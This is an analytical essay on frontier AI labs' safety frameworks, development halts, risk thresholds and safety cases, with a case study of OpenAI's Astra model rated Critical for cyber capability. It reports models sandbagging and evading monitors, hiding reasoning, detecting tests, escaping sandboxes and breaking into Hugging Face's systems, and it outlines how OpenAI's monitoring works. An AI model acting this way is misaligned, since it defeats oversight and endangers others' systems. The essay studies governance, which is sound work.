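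OpenAI now has a second document with somewhat different rules, the *Frontier Governance Framework* from May 2026, which explains how the company complies with laws in California and the European Union. It has three tiers of ability, and the top cybersecurity tier repeats the Critical test almost word for word. It covers much smaller disasters, starting at more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage from a single incident. It also covers harmful manipulation, though OpenAI calls its approach to that risk exploratory. If the remaining risk is acceptable, OpenAI may approve the model for further development, internal use and deployment. If it isn't, OpenAI won't deploy the model without more safeguards, but the document has no equally clear rule for stopping development.

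### The limits at other labs

Meta's *Frontier AI Framework* (February 2025) sets the limits closest to OpenAI's original pair. A model is High if it gives significant help towards a catastrophic scenario but doesn't make it possible to carry one out. Meta will not release such a model until safeguards bring the risk down to moderate. A model is Critical if it would uniquely enable someone to carry out such a scenario and Meta can't reduce that risk for the planned release. Meta then stops development and restricts access to a small number of experts.

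Because Meta's test includes the word "uniquely", a model may not meet it if people could do the same thing with other tools. OpenAI's 2025 biology test instead compares the model with the tools available in 2021, and Anthropic's 2026 threshold for new weapons gives a world with only the best AI models of 2023 as an example baseline. With a fixed date, a model doesn't look safer merely because similar models have come out since.

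Google DeepMind has one set of thresholds, called critical capability levels, rather than a lower set for release and a higher one for development. In the September update to its Frontier Safety Framework, Google DeepMind (2025) said that it applies safeguards before a model reaches these levels, as part of normal development. When a model reaches one, its safety case, a structured argument that the risk is acceptable, is reviewed before external launch. The update extended these reviews to large-scale internal deployment of models that reach the levels for AI research. The previous version, from February 2025, said only that a response plan "may" involve putting further development on hold. Version 3.1, from April 2026, added "tracked capability levels" in some areas.

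Anthropic also began with a single scale, its AI Safety Levels, which were sets of safeguards that became stricter as models became more capable. Williams and Freund explain that the original version of the policy required Anthropic to pause both development and deployment if it couldn't put the next level's safeguards in place in time. Version 2.2 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) still described a public commitment not to "train or deploy" models capable of catastrophic harm without safeguards that kept the risk acceptable. Training and release therefore had the same threshold, although they called for different safeguards.

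Anthropic replaced this arrangement in February 2026. Version 3.4 sets four thresholds: helping with known biological or chemical weapons, helping with new ones, being able to carry out serious sabotage, and automating research. For each, Anthropic lists what it plans to do and what it thinks the whole industry should do. Its plans include keeping its existing protections against weapons misuse and, for automated research, logging all critical AI development work and using AI to search the logs for problems. No general rule requires Anthropic to stop developing a model at a particular level.

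| Policy | Trigger | Before deployment | During development | Exception or condition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, December 2023 | High or Critical risk | Medium or lower after safeguards | High or lower after safeguards | Work that makes the model safer may continue |
| OpenAI, April 2025 | High or Critical capability | Safeguards that sufficiently minimise severe harm | At High, protect the weights; at Critical, halt until OpenAI has specified safeguards, and have enough of them in place | OpenAI may adjust safeguards if a rival releases a similar model without comparable ones |
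| Meta, February 2025 | High or Critical risk | At High, no release until the risk is moderate | At Critical, stop and restrict access to a few experts | Critical applies only if the model uniquely enables the threat |
| Google DeepMind, September 2025, updated April 2026 | A critical capability level | Review of the safety case | Safeguards before the level is reached; reviews of some large internal deployments | No separate, higher level for stopping development |
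| Anthropic, May 2025 | A capability that calls for the next safety level | Safeguards for that level | Safeguards for that level, or a pause | Anthropic could relax safeguards if rivals had weaker ones |
| Anthropic, July 2026 | Any of four capability thresholds | Existing weapons protections or better; published risk analysis | Monitoring, security work and regular risk reports | A duty to delay depends on what competitors are doing |

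A threshold's position means little without the duty attached to it, as the thresholds for AI that speeds up AI research show. OpenAI's Critical level requires either a superhuman research agent or a generation of progress, such as the step from its o1 model to o3, in a fifth of the time it took in 2024. A doubled pace of progress can meet Anthropic's threshold, if AI is plausibly a substantial cause. In Anthropic's illustration, better algorithms and more computing power together normally bring a ninefold gain each year, so a doubled pace would bring an 81-fold gain. The two companies use different baselines, but Anthropic's threshold would probably be reached first. Crossing it leads to monitoring, security projects and reports, whereas crossing OpenAI's leads to a halt unless adequate safeguards exist.

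### Is stopping at Critical too late?

Mowshowitz welcomed OpenAI's separate limits in 2023 but thought the development limit was in the wrong place. A lab that stops training only once a model is Critical already has a Critical model, which can be stolen, or cause harm during training, before anyone can react. He wanted OpenAI to stop whenever further development might plausibly make a model Critical, as measured before safeguards. He thought a lab that reached that level by accident should at least isolate the model and stop improving it, and might also have to delete it and tell the authorities.

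Mowshowitz also argued that at this level "you do not get to count your mitigations anymore" unless they are continuous. For example, a lab usually adds much of a model's refusal training after the model has acquired its abilities, so a score for the finished, protected model is little evidence of how dangerous it was in the weeks before. He added that nobody knows whether training itself is safe when the model can escape or hack almost anything.

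OpenAI's 2023 rule applied to models that had reached Critical "or are forecasted to reach" it, and required safeguards to be ready by the time a model got there. In OpenAI's hypothetical cybersecurity scenario, the company stops training six months before it expects the model to cross the threshold. Mowshowitz praised this wording and wanted more of it. The 2025 framework still applies to models forecast to reach Critical, and OpenAI promised to start work on safeguards when a model seemed likely to cross a threshold, even before a formal decision.

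But a forecast only helps if it comes early enough. In 2023, OpenAI planned to test its models whenever effective computing power (the amount of computing, adjusted for better algorithms) more than doubled, so an ability could appear between two tests. Better prompting can also reveal an ability a model already has. On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* that it could not rule out Critical abilities in Astra. It had reached this conclusion the night before, after several days of tests on a model that already existed. Mowshowitz had warned about this situation, although OpenAI had at least found the problem before release.

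Even a perfect forecast would not resolve Mowshowitz's other objection, which is that the lab should not let a model become Critical at all. OpenAI's rule requires the lab to prepare before a model reaches that level. In the invented scenario, OpenAI resumes training once it has enough safeguards, and the model then becomes Critical.

The strength of this objection depends on the danger. Isolated machines and short access lists can operate throughout training, so they pass his test of being continuous. They may work well against a model whose main danger is the biological knowledge it could give a malicious person, and Mowshowitz himself could imagine such a model being safe if nobody provoked it. They are less reassuring for a model at the Critical level for cybersecurity, because the lab's isolation is itself a well-defended computer system, the kind the model is good at breaking into.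 OpenAI's explanation of this level included attacks on its own infrastructure. For hacking and autonomy, there is a good case for a development limit below Critical, at least until a lab has strong evidence that its containment works.

The allowance for safety work causes a different problem, because work that makes a model safer can also make it more capable. Training a model to follow instructions more reliably, for example, may make it less likely to exceed its permissions, but also better at carrying out a long attack for someone who steals it. Still, a lab probably can't fix a dangerous model without working on it. In 2023, OpenAI let safety work continue past the development limit, and Mowshowitz accepted this if the company respected the spirit of the allowance. He thought this was the most important decision in the policy, and that people could easily fool themselves about it in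 the moment.

OpenAI did not repeat the allowance in 2025. Taken literally, "halt further development" could forbid training that makes a model safer, though the company probably didn't mean that. A narrower exception would be easier to defend. It could allow tests and repairs on an isolated copy, and require the lab to discard any version that scored higher on the dangerous ability than the original.

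Stopping earlier has drawbacks too. Mowshowitz thought High and Critical were often close together, so a lab that stopped whenever Critical was plausible might have to stop soon after reaching High. The lab would lose much of the time the gap was meant to give it to build safeguards, and defenders would not have the stronger model. He would accept these drawbacks because he was uncomfortable with a lab training a Critical hacking model at all, even if only its own staff used it.

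OpenAI has since begun to distinguish more stages in a model's life. Its *Managing frontier AI risk*, from November 2026, sets out different protections for research, internal deployment and external deployment. During research, the emphasis is on containing models in sandboxes. Mowshowitz was prepared to count this kind of continuous safeguard, provided the sandbox is harder to break than the systems the model has already broken.

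## How does a lab tell whether a model has crossed a limit?

A lab has to estimate a model's risk indirectly, by measuring some of what the model can do and then judging how much harm could follow and how much of that harm the safeguards would prevent.

### From a threat model to a verdict

The first step in OpenAI's April 2025 framework is a threat model, an account of how somebody could use the model to cause severe harm, or how the model could cause it by acting alone. OpenAI sets thresholds for a danger only if it can describe a plausible route to severe harm and measure the abilities involved. The harm must also be immediate or irreparable, and something people could not cause using only the tools of 2021.

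A lab uses its threat model to describe a capability, such as helping someone with basic technical training make a known biological weapon. No lab can test this directly, since it would have to ask beginners to make a weapon, so labs use substitute tests. OpenAI's biology tests covered five stages of making and using a biological weapon, from the first idea to the release of the agent, and included questions about fixing problems in the laboratory. For each automated test, OpenAI decides beforehand what score would suggest that a model has reached the threshold. If a model reaches that score, OpenAI can order slower investigations, such as laboratory studies or attempts by experts to get dangerous help from the model.

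A low score is reassuring only if the testers tried hard to draw out the model's full ability, which is called elicitation. OpenAI removes most refusals and uses the best available scaffolds, which are programs that let a model use tools and work through long tasks. Simple changes, such as allowing more attempts, can also matter a lot. A model that solves a problem in 10% of attempts will probably fail if tested once, but it has an 88% chance of succeeding at least once in 20 attempts. Anthropic admitted in October 2024 that some of its tests had left out basic techniques, including taking the best of several attempts. OpenAI treats even its best result as a lower bound on the model's ability, because somebody may later find a better method.

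Staff then list the ways the planned release could lead to severe harm, match safeguards to each, and decide how to measure whether the safeguards work well enough. OpenAI's safety advisory group reaches its verdict by "holistic judgment", so a high test score alone doesn't determine the outcome. This lets the group disregard faulty tests, but also wrongly dismiss sound ones.

### Capability thresholds and numerical limits

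Most labs draw their lines at abilities, but they could draw them at amounts of risk. Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024), in *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, compared the two approaches. A numerical risk threshold has roughly this form:

*The probability that the model causes harm of at least size H within a year must not exceed p.*

For dangers that already exist, such as cyberattacks, p would usually be the increase the model causes. Regulators in other industries set limits of this kind, and Koessler and colleagues collected several examples.

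| Activity | Harm | Unacceptable above | Acceptable below |
|---|---|---|---|
| US aviation | Failure that prevents safe flight and landing | 1 in a billion per flight-hour | No second figure |
| UK nuclear power | Death of a member of the public | 1 in 10,000 per plant-year | 1 in a million per plant-year |
| UK transport of dangerous substances | 1,000 deaths | 1 in 10,000 per year | 1 in a million per year |
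| Swiss fixed installations and tunnels | 1,000 deaths | 1 in a billion per year | 1 in 100 billion per year |

At the aviation limit, an airliner that flies 3,000 hours a year has about a three-in-a-million chance of such a failure each year. A UK nuclear operator whose risk lies between the two figures must keep reducing it until further reduction would cost far more than it is worth.

OpenAI's framework defines how large a harm must be to count as severe, but sets no maximum probability for such a harm. OpenAI reported in its Frontier Governance Framework of May 2026 that it estimates the probability of some harms, though its risk tiers still describe abilities. Frameworks commonly lack a maximum probability. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* gave one company 8% for defining its risk tolerance, and recommended that the company state the most risk it would accept as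 a probability and a severity.

A hypothetical example shows how a lab could use such a number. Suppose the lab will accept an added 1 in 1,000 chance per year of an attack that kills at least 1,000 people. It believes that five groups attempt such an attack each year, and that without AI each has a 1 in 100,000 chance of succeeding.

- If the model raises each group's chance to 1 in 10,000, the added risk is about 5 × (0.0001 − 0.00001) = 0.00045, which is within the limit.
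- If the model raises each group's chance to 1 in 1,000, the added risk is about 5 × (0.001 − 0.00001) = 0.005, or five times the limit.

The lab could therefore set its capability threshold at the point where the model would raise a group's chance to about 2 in 10,000. If safeguards kept nine in ten groups from getting any help, the lab could release the more dangerous model, because the added risk would fall to about 0.0005.

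Koessler and colleagues recommend that a lab choose a tolerable level of risk, work out which abilities would push the risk above it, and then mainly test for those abilities. The lab can then hold different dangers to the same standard, which is difficult if one team sets the limit for hacking ability and another sets it for biology. Fixing a number in advance also makes it harder for the lab to accept whatever risk it later estimates. It also forces the lab to consider how likely a harm is, whereas in 2024 companies seemed to consider mostly whether an ability could lead to a disaster.

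The weak point of the example is the estimate of five groups. If there are fifty, the added risk is ten times higher, and the lab has no good way to check the number. There are few past AI incidents to learn from. The lab knows what its model can do, but governments hold most of the intelligence on who might misuse it. A lab that wants to release a model can also choose the lower figure without obviously cheating. Koessler and colleagues suggest asking separate assessors to estimate separate steps of an attack, so that no single assessor controls the total. Even so, Koessler and colleagues concluded that risk estimates were too unreliable to be the only basis for a decision.

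Whoever sets a limit also has to decide which dangers and what period it covers. US regulators used to allow a risk of 30 in a million from each of three dangers of a rocket launch, then replaced these limits with a single limit of 100 in a million for all three together. A lab that accepts a risk of one in 1,000 from each of three dangers is accepting nearly three in 1,000 overall. A limit that covers only harm within 12 months could miss a weapon that takes several years to build.

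Two years later, capability thresholds were still the usual practice, according to *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026), which criticises them for leaving out much of what determines the risk, such as who the attackers are. The paper also found that companies often don't include the safety margin that the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI requires. This margin is meant to allow for weak elicitation, later improvements to the model, and people getting around safeguards.

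Researchers have started to produce the missing estimates, at least for hacking. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) starts with the risk from cyberattacks without AI and adjusts each factor using models' scores on hacking tests. It then combines the results in a Bayesian network, a set of linked probabilities, to estimate how much AI increases the expected harm. Methods like this are probably not ready to be the basis for release decisions. But if a lab published its estimate, outsiders could at least dispute the assumption about the five groups, which a bare capability threshold hides.

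### What a flag and a pass imply

Suppose a test flags 80% of dangerous models but also 20% of safe ones. A model passes if the test finds no dangerous ability. Before testing, the lab thinks a model of this kind has a 10% chance of being dangerous, so out of 1,000 such models, 100 would be dangerous and 900 safe.

| Result | Dangerous models | Safe models | Chance that a model with this result is dangerous |
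|---|---|---|---|
| Flag | 80 | 180 | 80 ÷ 260 = 31% |
| Pass | 20 | 720 | 20 ÷ 740 = 2.7% |

Most of the flagged models are safe, because safe models outnumbered dangerous ones nine to one to begin with. A pass lowers the chance that a model is dangerous from one in ten to about one in 37.

A lab's next step should depend on what it has to show. Suppose one lab adds safeguards only when a model is more likely than not to be dangerous. Even a flag raises the chance of danger to only 31%, so this lab never adds safeguards, whatever the test result, and all 100 dangerous models go out unprotected. A second lab runs the same test but leaves safeguards off only if the chance of danger is below 1%. Even a pass lowers the chance to only 2.7%, so this lab protects every model, whatever the result, including the 900 safe ones.

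A second test would help if its mistakes were unrelated to the first one's. If a model passed both tests, the chance that it is dangerous would fall to 0.7%, low enough for the second lab to leave safeguards off. If both tests flagged it, the chance would rise to 64%, high enough for the first lab to add them. If the tests disagreed, the chance would stay at 10%. In practice, two tests that ask about the same textbook knowledge will tend to be wrong about the same models.

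Which lab has the better rule depends on how much harm each kind of mistake does. If adding needless safeguards does 1 unit of harm, and releasing a dangerous model without them does 100, the lab should add safeguards whenever the chance of danger is above about 1%, assuming they work. The ratio could easily be higher for catastrophic harms, which is the basic argument for requiring a lab to rule out danger instead of waiting for proof of it.

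The lab's starting estimate of the danger also matters, and it rises as models improve. If the lab thinks the next model has a 50% chance of being dangerous, the chance is still 20% after the model passes the same test.

### The "cannot rule out" standard

Anthropic and OpenAI have both acted like the second lab. In May 2025, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with its stricter ASL-3 safeguards without having determined that the model needed them. Its policy at the time required these safeguards unless Anthropic had found that a model was sufficiently far below the threshold. The model had clearly outperformed its predecessor on important tests, so Anthropic "could not rule out the need" for the safeguards. It kept the option of removing them if further tests showed that the model was below the threshold.

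OpenAI reported in May 2026 that it too had treated models as over a threshold when it could not rule out that they were, even without direct evidence. It did the same with Astra in August, then decided on 1 September that the model had in fact reached Critical.

The standard fits the tests labs have. A model that can't answer basic questions about viruses is very unlikely to guide a beginner through making one, but a model that answers them all might still be a poor guide. OpenAI says some of its own tests can help show that a model is below a threshold but can't establish that it is above one.

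Much of the burden of added safeguards falls on people who meant no harm, such as the customers whose harmless requests Anthropic's classifiers blocked. OpenAI delayed Astra and warned that its checks might interrupt work with no direct connection to cybersecurity. A lab that adds safeguards because it is unsure also has little evidence to persuade governments or other labs to do the same, as Anthropic found.

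These drawbacks seem acceptable when the result is a set of filters, but much less so at a development limit, where the same standard would stop training because the model might be dangerous. In February 2026, Anthropic concluded that Claude Opus 4.6 was below its threshold for automating AI research, but added that confidently ruling this out was becoming harder and more subjective than it would like. It therefore also published a report on the model's sabotage risk. If tests can no longer rule out danger for any new model, a lab that applied the standard strictly would have to halt development until it had adequate safeguards or better tests, which gives it a strong motive to find a softer standard.

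### What weakens a verdict

A test stops being informative once every new model gets the same result. If it flags all 1,000 models in the example, the chance that a flagged model is dangerous is 10%, the same as the lab's estimate before the test. Anthropic's quick biology tests were close to this point by February 2026, and the company called the result a "zone of ambiguity". Astra scored 100% on a test of writing exploits for known software flaws, and OpenAI built a new test from recent flaws in case the model's training data had included answers to the old one.

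The opposite problem arises if a model recognises a test and does worse on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging. Suppose sandbagging cuts the test's detection rate from 80% to 40%. Of the 780 models that then pass, 60 (7.7%) are dangerous, so the lab learns very little from a pass. A second test may not help, since a model that recognises one test may well recognise the next.

OpenAI made sandbagging a research category in 2025. It planned either to find tests that overcome sandbagging or to assume a cautious upper bound on the model's ability. In version 3.4 of its policy, from July 2026, Anthropic declined to guarantee that it could keep showing its models to be safe from sabotage, partly because they may increasingly be able to "detect and manipulate testing". It also recommended that labs treat key evidence as suspect once AI systems do much of the research behind a risk assessment.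 These warnings don't establish how often a model has fooled a test that mattered, but they come from companies that run the tests and have an interest in trusting them.

Labs also have little time to test. After its first warning about Astra, OpenAI needed more than three weeks to decide that the model had Critical abilities. Laboratory studies can take so long that newer models come out before they finish. In 2024 Anthropic doubled the interval between its rounds of testing from three months to six to avoid rushed work, though a longer interval also means that a new ability can go unnoticed for longer. In 2025 OpenAI cited its faster releases as a reason to rely on automated tests. Quick tests have therefore become more important, even though they have become less informative, at least in biology.

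Even after a lab correctly assesses a model's abilities, it must decide whether the model's safeguards are good enough. OpenAI's 2025 framework is vague on this point, as ailabwatch complained. In the invented attack case, safeguards that stop 90% of groups leave an added risk of 0.0005, and safeguards that stop 99% leave a tenth of that, but someone could call either level "sufficient". Anthropic now recommends that developers make a "strong argument" for safety, and acknowledges that companies may differ greatly on what counts as a good assessment.

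### Safety cases

Before a launch, Google DeepMind reviews a safety case, a kind of structured argument that engineers in several other industries already write. The lab starts with the overall claim that a system's risk is acceptable in a particular setting. It then divides this claim into smaller ones that would together make it true and gives evidence for each, so readers can see which ones they doubt.

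Buhl, Korbak and colleagues (2024), in *Safety case template for frontier AI*, provide a template for the simplest kind of case, an argument that a model lacks the ability to do serious harm through hacking. Such a case might rest on four claims:

1. The lab has identified the main ways in which the model could help an attacker.
2. The tests cover the abilities that each of these would need.
3. The testers drew out the model's full ability.
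4. The model scored far enough below the danger level to allow for later improvements in how people use it.

The argument holds only if all four claims are true. If each is 95% likely and they are independent, the argument is only about 81% likely to hold. To reduce the doubt to 1%, the lab would need to be about 99.75% sure of each claim, and that is very hard to achieve for the first one.

Once a model has the ability, the lab has to base its case for safety on its safeguards. For a model that might act against its developers' intentions, OpenAI's 2025 framework suggests several possible claims, including that the model reliably follows instructions, that monitoring would stop it in time, and that it has no access to the systems it would need. One safeguard can make up for another. If two safeguards each fail 10% of the time, for unrelated reasons, both fail together only 1% of the time.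 But it is hard to show that the reasons are unrelated, since a model good enough at hacking might disable the monitoring and break out of its sandbox in the same attack.

A good safety case also includes the conditions that would make it invalid. For example, a better elicitation method would be a reason to re-examine the third claim above. OpenAI's May 2026 framework similarly requires a written justification for accepting a model's risk, and that justification must cover foreseeable changes that could undermine it.

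Ziosi and colleagues question whether safety cases suit AI. Engineers developed them for mature technologies, and they are less useful when the risks are numerous, poorly defined or hard to model. No safety case can rule out a danger that nobody has thought of, and a polished one may make people feel safer than they should. This is a serious objection to treating a safety case as proof, but an unstructured judgement has the same blind spots and makes them harder to find. A more practical difficulty is that the lab writes the case for its own model. Koessler and colleagues thought that regulators could ask for safety cases to check a company's risk estimates, but might still have to produce their own estimates, because companies have a reason to keep theirs low.

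## What have labs done when a model reached the line?

In September 2026, OpenAI rated its model Astra Critical, the level at which the company's rules call for a halt in development. Its earlier models had reached only High. OpenAI slowed its work on Astra and postponed the release, but it never stopped development altogether, and it released the model 27 days after its first warning. In the spring, Anthropic had held back a model with similar hacking abilities, although its policy set no limit for hacking. In November, Anthropic delayed training its next model and called the delay voluntary.

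### Astra, from warning to release

OpenAI disclosed in July 2026 that its own models had broken into Hugging Face's systems, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). Its Astra model took no part in the break-in. But Michael Dalton, a member of OpenAI's technical staff, told a security conference in the first week of August that the company was already slowing its research to improve security when the first worrying results for Astra arrived, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities*.

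When OpenAI announced on 7 August that it could not rule out a Critical rating for Astra, it paused any internal work on the model if that work did not yet meet stricter security controls, such as isolated test environments, limits on network access and better protection of the weights. OpenAI also started monitoring every use of Astra as an agent, including in training and tests. A White House official told Axios that the company had voluntarily told the administration that it planned to delay the release.

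OpenAI gave a fuller account on 18 August. By then its two-week pause in reinforcement learning had ended, but its largest planned run was still on hold. Engineers still had to move many Astra workloads to more secure systems, and safety and alignment work had priority.

The same post described the new monitoring, in which detectors that need little computing power inspect a model's internal activity at every step and pass anything suspicious to slower automated investigators that need more. OpenAI aimed to alert staff within 30 minutes of a worrying sign. For the most serious alerts, staff then had to pause the work unless they could establish within another 30 minutes that it was a false alarm. A model could therefore keep working for an hour after a worrying sign within these targets, which seems long for one that can attack well-defended systems unaided. The monitoring used about 20%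 as much computing power as the work it watched, which suggests that OpenAI wanted to do more than look careful.

OpenAI restarted the large run on 28 August but kept holding back some smaller experiments. On 1 September it announced that Astra had reached Critical, and in the same post judged its safeguards good enough for release. OpenAI released the model two days later.

### Which delays did the threshold cause?

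The incident and the threshold overlapped, and press reports often treated the resulting delays as one pause. OpenAI's own explanations allow a rough separation.

| What OpenAI delayed | How long | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Research runs in which frontier models could execute code or use tools with internet access | Until OpenAI had cleared each workload | The Hugging Face incident |
| Reinforcement learning on its latest models, including some training for Astra | Two weeks | The Hugging Face incident |
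| Its largest reinforcement learning run, for future versions of Astra | Until 28 August | New safety and security requirements, which followed both events |
| Astra work that fell short of the stricter controls | From 7 August until each workload complied | The possible Critical rating |
| Astra's release | Until 3 September | The possible Critical rating |

The threshold therefore explains less of the slowdown than it might seem to. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) mentioned the pause alongside the company's commitment to stop development at Critical, and quoted OpenAI as saying that the new safeguards were "not a direct reaction to Hugging Face specifically". But on 1 September OpenAI said the two-week training pause was a response to the incident. The threshold's clearest effects were the pause in non-compliant Astra work, the extra monitoring and the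 later release. Nobody outside the company can tell how long the release was delayed, because the original date was never clear.

### What the tests showed

Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, which shows that it could turn known software flaws into working attacks. But the first half of OpenAI's Critical definition is about flaws that nobody knows about yet.

For its newer test, OpenAI used 20 serious, recently disclosed flaws in V8, the part of Chrome that runs web pages' code. Astra succeeded much more often than the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol and needed far less output, so memory is unlikely to explain its skill. The test covered only one program and started from known flaws, although Astra also found and used two unknown ones. OpenAI ran the test with advanced cyber access that ordinary users don't get.

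The expert assessments matched the definition most closely. Astra found unknown flaws in a browser and an operating system, both well defended, and combined them into working attacks. The definition refers to "many" such systems, but OpenAI's announcement described only these two, so the rating must have rested partly on a judgement that the skill would carry over to others. That judgement seems reasonable, and it is easier to believe than the opposite judgement would have been because it was bad for OpenAI's business.

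The remaining figures concern the safeguards. Astra refused 91.5% of cyber jailbreaks and Sol refused 59%, though the gap is probably due in part to how OpenAI built its tests. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), other AI models wrote the prompts in its fixed jailbreak tests to defeat earlier models, so Sol was likely to do badly. But half of the prompts came from an attacker that OpenAI had not used to produce Astra's training data, so Astra is less likely to have simply learned to spot familiar tricks.

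A refusal rate also offers less protection against someone who keeps trying. If each attempt had an independent 8.5% chance of success, an attacker would have about a 59% chance of succeeding at least once in ten attempts. With Sol, the chance would be above 99%. Real attempts are not independent, and OpenAI adds filters and account checks that these tests left out, so these figures don't predict misuse. But they show why OpenAI could not have relied on refusals alone.

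OpenAI also needed evidence that Astra would not attack anything on its own initiative. In the simulation where Sol had often gone after decoy targets, Astra never did. Six days after the release, OpenAI added a caution to the system card that a model with no failures in such tests is not necessarily reliable elsewhere, partly because models can detect when they are being tested.

The least reassuring finding was that Astra is harder to monitor than Sol. It has more control over its written reasoning and is less likely to put incriminating information there. OpenAI found that Astra, when told to evade the monitors, could deliberately underperform in tests without detection and could sometimes carry out sabotage tasks unnoticed. Monitoring was OpenAI's second layer of protection against a model acting on its own, after alignment training. The company pointed out that the evasion appeared mostly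 under instruction, and that Astra broke safety restrictions less often than Sol. So alignment training had apparently become a stronger protection and monitoring a weaker one, but the evidence for stronger alignment comes largely from tests that a model might recognise as tests.

### How Astra would have fared under the 2023 rules

OpenAI replaced its 2023 framework in April 2025, so it could not have broken it in 2026. The old rules are still a useful comparison because they set out what OpenAI would do about a model like this one.

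In the company's hypothetical scenario, the lab stops training six months before it expects the model to reach Critical for cybersecurity. It then tests the model every month with and without safeguards, and finds that the safeguards lower the risk to High. A qualified independent auditor, if one is available, confirms this before the lab resumes the training that would take the model to Critical.

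With Astra, OpenAI did not have six months to prepare, and 11 days after the warning many Astra workloads still did not meet the new security requirements. OpenAI was installing safeguards that, under the 2023 rules, should already have been in place.

The pause was also narrower than the imagined one, because OpenAI sorted its work on Astra into runs that met the new controls and runs that didn't. This approach has some support in the old framework, under which pausing was a last resort and the advisory group was supposed to prefer targeted measures. Sorting is sensible if the controls are good, but in the scenario an auditor checks that they are before work resumes. OpenAI reported outside jailbreak testing of Astra and planned for government agencies and safety organisations to test the model's abilities, but its announcements did not describe an independent finding that the remaining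 risk was acceptable.

Release would have been the harder test under the 2023 rules. OpenAI would have had to lower Astra's score two levels, from Critical to Medium, while its testers tried their best to draw out the dangerous ability. A single jailbreak that got past all the filters would have given a tester access to a Critical model. Astra might have passed if the score had counted the filters and restricted access, but nobody can say because OpenAI no longer produces such a score.

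OpenAI did follow the old text in one respect. That text called for "dependable evidence" that such a model would not start Critical-level tasks unprompted, and OpenAI tried to provide it with the decoy tests, though "dependable" is a strong word for evidence from those tests.

### Was there ever a Critical standard?

Whether OpenAI obeyed its April 2025 order to halt development until it had specified Critical safeguards depends on when the order took effect.

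If the order to halt applied only after a formal Critical rating, it stopped nothing, because OpenAI published the rating and its account of the safeguards such a model needs in the same post, on 1 September. If it applied from 7 August, when OpenAI could no longer rule Critical out, all work to make Astra more capable should have stopped until the safeguards were specified, but only part of that work did.

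In OpenAI's defense, by 18 August it had defined stronger security requirements and begun to put them in place, and it restarted the large run only after they applied to it. The order doesn't oblige the company to publish its standard. But between 7 and 18 August, some Astra work may have continued under controls that OpenAI had not yet described as a standard for Critical models. OpenAI applied the "cannot rule out" test promptly when deciding to add precautions, but it doesn't seem to have applied it to the halt.

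The closest thing to a published standard is the passage headed "Safeguards required for critical capabilities" in OpenAI's 1 September post. It has two aims, which apply to development as well as release. First, safeguards must robustly prevent malicious people from using the model to attack well-defended systems. Second, safeguards must quickly detect and contain harmful actions the model takes without authority, and the model itself must meet a very high standard of alignment. The passage has no figure for how many jailbreaks may succeed or how quickly staff must contain a model. For High capabilities, OpenAI had published an appendix in 2025 with examples of suitable safeguards and ways to check that they work.

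The system card also lists the steps OpenAI took internally. The company encrypted saved copies of the model, tightened access to them, and required new versions to pass alignment tests before staff could use them widely as coding agents. These measures are useful, but outsiders don't know which ones OpenAI considered essential, so they can't use the list as a standard for judging whether the next Critical model is safe enough to train.

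OpenAI's promised revision of the Preparedness Framework could supply a standard for the Critical capability level. By early December, though, the company did not appear to have published one as detailed as its standard for the High level.

### What critics and OpenAI made of it

Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is slowing down its next model over 'critical' cyber risk*, asked whether the company had caught the danger in time. Over the preceding three weeks, OpenAI's agents had escaped from their test environments at least three times. Constantin noted that OpenAI had deliberately lowered its safeguards in those tests, but a model better at hacking would be harder to contain with the same kind of safeguards. The escapes are a strong argument against continuing any work on Astra in early August. That argument was weaker by the end of the month, when the isolation was better, although most of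 the evidence for the improvement comes from OpenAI.

Boaz Barak, a safety researcher at OpenAI, wrote that he was proud the company was "erring on the side of caution". OpenAI announced its doubts 25 days before it decided they were justified. Axios was less approving of the two leading labs, writing that they were releasing models to selected partners first and slowing some launches, "but neither is stopping".

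Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* reports that OpenAI acknowledged the limits would also hinder legitimate work by businesses and agencies trying to fix their own systems. Fouad Matin, an OpenAI researcher, replied that without safeguards the same abilities could make attackers more effective. Both points are true, and the 2025 framework gives no method for weighing them against each other.

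In 2023, Mowshowitz warned that OpenAI's framework depended on people honouring its spirit. By that measure, OpenAI did fairly well. It spent heavily on monitoring, gave Astra an unwelcome rating and told the public early. It did less well on the halt itself. To honour the framework's spirit, it could have stopped all capability work on Astra for the few weeks it took to finish the controls.

### Claude Mythos Preview

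Anthropic had faced a similar decision four months earlier. In April 2026 it published a system card for Claude Mythos Preview, a model that could find and exploit unknown flaws in major operating systems and web browsers without human help. Anthropic gave the model to a few partners for defensive work and withheld it from everyone else.

According to a footnote in the system card, Anthropic's decision "does not stem from Responsible Scaling Policy requirements". None of the policy's thresholds covered customers who use a model to hack, and Anthropic concluded that the catastrophic risks it did assess under the policy remained low. By contrast, OpenAI's rules would probably have covered both the development and the release of Mythos Preview, because the model's published description closely resembles OpenAI's definition of Critical.

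In *Claude Mythos*, Mowshowitz thought Anthropic was plainly right to hold the model back, because general release would have given attackers unknown flaws in nearly all important software. People disagreed more about what the episode showed about the policy. One reader, replying to the post *Anthropic is really pushing the frontier*, objected to the conclusion that the policy had failed to gate the release. The reader thought Anthropic had found a specific danger that fell outside the policy, which was concerned with more general ones. That may well be how Anthropic saw it, but a policy on catastrophic risk has a gap if it doesn't cover the most dangerous thing the company's best model can do, and Anthropic's staff had to fill that gap with their own judgement.

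They filled that gap only for release. Anthropic arranged a 24-hour alignment review before wide internal use of an early version, which it had never done before, and opened the model to staff on 24 February. A later Anthropic risk report describes heavy internal use for coding and producing data. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reports that in August staff were also heavily using a successor, "Model 2", which the company had no plans to release. Withholding the models from release still left the dangers of theft and of the models' own actions.

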